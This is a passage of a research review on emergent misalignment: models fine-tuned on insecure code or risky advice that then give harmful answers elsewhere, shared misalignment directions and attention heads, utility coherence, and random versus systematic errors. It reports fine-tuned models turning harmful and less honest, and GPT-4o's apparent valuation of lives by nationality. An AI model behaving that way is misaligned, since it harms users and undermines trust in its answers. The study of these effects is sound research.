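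Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution in another way. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on risky financial advice, using five schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No run fitted the training data at least as well as another while behaving much better on other topics, which could have been a sign of a narrower solution. The differences between runs also shrank as the researchers tested more answers. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to reach, because every run used the same data and nothing in the training penalised bad behaviour on other topics.

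Betley and colleagues tested a Qwen model every ten steps as it was trained on flawed code. The training began to affect its coding before step 40, but its answers to general questions did not become detectably worse until later. They compare this with grokking. But the model kept getting better at writing flawed code as its other answers got worse, so the result can be explained without supposing that one circuit replaced another.

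These experiments also start from a model that already has concepts such as harmful advice. They support the idea that a small general change is easier to learn than a conditional one. They don't show that a long training run would merge 200 existing rules into one value. Merging them would require removing rules that work.

### A spread that fades with distance

The general solution may apply less broadly than its name suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve combinations of model and harmful dataset, using open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. For each of 822 prompts, it measured how far the original model's activations were from their average over the training prompts, then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for harm.

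The farther a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the answer tended to be. The average rank correlation was −0.73 (−1 would mean a perfect reverse ordering), compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues changed the format of the training data but kept its content, rewriting advice as code or code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average.

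A language model assigned the harm scores, and on a sample of 200 answers its scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with human scores. In the datasets of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so part of the effect may reflect how much freedom a question leaves, though that doesn't explain the same pattern for insecure code.

If fine-tuning had simply switched the model to "give harmful answers", distance should not have mattered. But a compact change can still have an effect that fades. Many of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, the addition to a layer consists of two lists of numbers, a and b, and it changes the layer's output for an input x by

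b · (a · x)

The product a · x is a single number that measures how strongly the input matches the pattern in a, and it sets how much of b is added to the output. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, a and b together contain 10,000 numbers, while the layer itself has 25 million weights. Betley and colleagues cite studies in which a single addition of this kind was enough to cause emergent misalignment. If a matches the training prompts, the effect is weaker for prompts that resemble them less. So the pattern that Li and colleagues found is compatible with a very small change, though such a change works only because the rest of the model can already produce harmful answers.

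### Looking for a shared representation

If a model had one broad value that governed good and bad behaviour, different kinds of harmful training might all cause the same internal change. Researchers look for this change by subtracting the model's average activations during good answers from those during bad ones. They can add the resulting pattern, called a direction, to the model's activations to make bad behaviour more common, or remove it to make bad behaviour rarer.

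As Li and colleagues recount, Soligo, Turner and co-authors found in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different datasets had very similar directions. Their cosine similarity was mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with more varied datasets, including one of unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

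| Model | Datasets compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Risky financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

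The directions were similar when the datasets had similar formats. Removing a different model's direction could increase misalignment. An Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. The rate fell to 1.3% when Li and colleagues removed the model's own direction, but rose to 15.3% when they removed the insecure-code model's direction instead.

This is evidence against a single shared representation of misbehaviour, at least one that this method can find. However, the method picks up every difference between the two sets of answers, including style, so a direction from a model that has learned to write code may represent much besides harm.

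In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for components shared by misaligned models. They fine-tuned three versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. For each version, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention mechanism, by how far each head pushed the original model toward that version's misaligned direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. Random rankings would produce about 0.001 such heads on average, though this estimate ignores the fact that heads in some layers are more likely to rank highly.

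They then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model:

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Copying their outputs from one version into a second restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the second version's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

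This is better evidence of shared machinery than a similarity between directions, because changing the heads changed the behaviour. But the test used only nine prompts and one small model. All three datasets also consist of advice, the format in which Li and colleagues also found similar directions, so a version trained on insecure code would be a harder test. Replacing the five heads still left at least 11% of answers misaligned, so they don't account for all the misalignment.

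Another result suggests that harmful fine-tuning can leave an existing representation in place. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) extracted a direction for honesty from Llama 3.3 70B, then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice. The fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. Adding the old honesty direction raised that score to 79.4% or 74.6%, depending on the method, which is higher than before the fine-tuning. It lowered the misaligned share only to 24.2% or 20.8%. So honesty overlaps with the other damaged behaviour, but the honesty direction doesn't control all of it.

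### Back and forth

An attractor should pull a model back after a disturbance. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 examples of safe advice restored good behaviour, and the model then stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. These results at first looked like strong evidence of an attractor.

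Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time, so the apparent attractor was largely a side effect of the length difference in the data.

They also tracked the added weights during training. In the first round, the weights changed direction abruptly around step 200, similar to a turn that Turner and co-authors had linked to the onset of misalignment. There was no such turn in later rounds, and across training these signs in the weights did not consistently match the behaviour. Most of this evidence comes from one model and eight questions. The evidence also doesn't rule out an attractor in ordinary training, because each round pushed the model toward new data instead of letting it settle on the old.

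### Choices that fit a single scale

Another way to test for coherent values is to ask a model to make many choices and see whether they fit together. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They put each pair in both orders and combined the answers. Then they fitted a model in which every outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

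P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts the result into a probability. If x's utility is one point higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the formula gives an 84% chance of choosing x. When the formula predicts a model's choices well, those choices are consistent with a single utility scale.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

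If training makes values more coherent, we should expect this kind of result. But the study compares finished models, so it doesn't show any model's values becoming simpler during training. It mostly ranks models by a test of general knowledge, and a more knowledgeable model may give more consistent answers just because it understands the scenarios better. The larger models' utilities also resembled one another, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Models might therefore have learned a fairly consistent outlook from text without compressing anything.

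The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o seemed willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = a · ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference in b. A tenfold rate requires a difference of 2.3 when a = 1, but only 0.23 when a = 0.1. If a model's utilities depend only weakly on the number of lives, a slight preference between countries can therefore look like an extreme bias.

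Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was part of the problem. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer and again found unequal preferences. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

They also gave five leading models of the time 180 questions from opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an answer's number instead of its full text, often changed the responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In a simulated hiring task, asking for reasons before a rating also changed some preferences.

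These findings weaken the claim about lives more than the claim about coherence. Khan and colleagues did not repeat the test with 500 outcomes, and their experiment doesn't explain why cycles become rarer in larger models. GPT-4o may have given neutral answers because it had no preference until the question forced it to choose, or because it had learned a separate rule for sensitive comparisons that hides a preference. In the second case, its values include an exception. According to the small-circuit argument, training should remove such an exception unless the data require it, but they may well require it here, since developers train models to avoid such judgements.

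### Random errors and systematic ones

A model with one coherent but wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, whereas a model with conflicting tendencies might fail differently on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose a model's code passes a test on 70% of attempts, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The average score is 0.3 short of perfect, so the squared bias is 0.09. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The total error is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30, so the error-incoherence is 0.21/0.30, or 70%.

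Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. In every setting, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The errors in the longer attempts were much more random, though accuracy was about the same.

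On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more systematic than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to remove the randomness, and that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

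That conclusion goes beyond what the tasks can show about values. Most of the tasks have a correct answer, and a wrong answer to a physics question doesn't reveal what a model values. The open-ended safety questions had no target answer against which to calculate bias, so the researchers could measure only how much the answers varied. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones complete much longer tasks.

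Error-incoherence can change for reasons unrelated to a model's values. For a single pass-or-fail test, it always equals the pass rate, so a model that goes from passing 10% of the time to passing 70% looks less coherent. This can't explain the difference between long and short attempts, because their scores were similar. Averaging several attempts lowers error-incoherence without changing the model's weights, as Hägele and colleagues also found. For the model that passes 70% of the time, averaging ten independent attempts reduces the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 and the error-incoherence from 70% to 19%.

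### Coherent choices from a messy network

Even perfectly coherent choices would not reveal how large the circuit behind them is. With 500 outcomes, a table with a separate one-bit answer for each pair would take 124,750 bits and could easily contain cycles. A list with one ten-bit score per outcome would take only 5,000 bits and could not produce cycles, because numbers have an order. The absence of cycles is therefore evidence against the table, but not against a list of scores that follow from no principle.

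A real model can't have stored scores for 500 descriptions that researchers had only just written, but it could work out each score from hundreds of overlapping rules of thumb, much as Llama 3 adds numbers. One rule might add points for outcomes that save lives, and another might subtract points for coercion. As long as each rule scores one outcome at a time, the total is a utility and the choices are transitive, however many rules there are. The model would pass most of Mazeika and colleagues' tests of coherence without having simplified its values.

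Conversely, a compact circuit can behave incoherently. The rule "always choose option A" takes no gates, yet a model that follows it reverses every preference when the options swap places. Mazeika and colleagues' method would treat this model as indifferent, because it combines the answers from both orders. A model with a single broad value can also make random errors. If working out what best serves that value takes 100 steps, and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it gets all of them right on only 37% of attempts. Longer reasoning would make its failures more common and more varied, even though its goal stayed the same. A large table of wrong answers would instead produce the same mistakes every time.

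Mazeika and colleagues trained simple probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations, and in larger models the probes did almost as well as the utilities fitted to the choices. This shows that the activations contain information about utility, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information to choose or how many weights are needed to compute it. Haseeb and Tahir replaced attention heads, which tests whether a component matters. But the number of heads that matter doesn't measure the circuit's size, because those heads may depend on a great deal of computation in earlier layers.

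A better test would follow one model through training and search each saved snapshot of its weights for the smallest set of components that reproduces the model's choices on new dilemmas. Hardness results for circuit discovery show that finding the true minimum is infeasible in general, but using the same search method on every snapshot would give comparable upper limits on its size. If the set shrank while the choices stayed the same, that would be evidence that training was simplifying the model's values. If the choices became more consistent while the set stayed the same size or grew, something other than simplification would be making the model more coherent.
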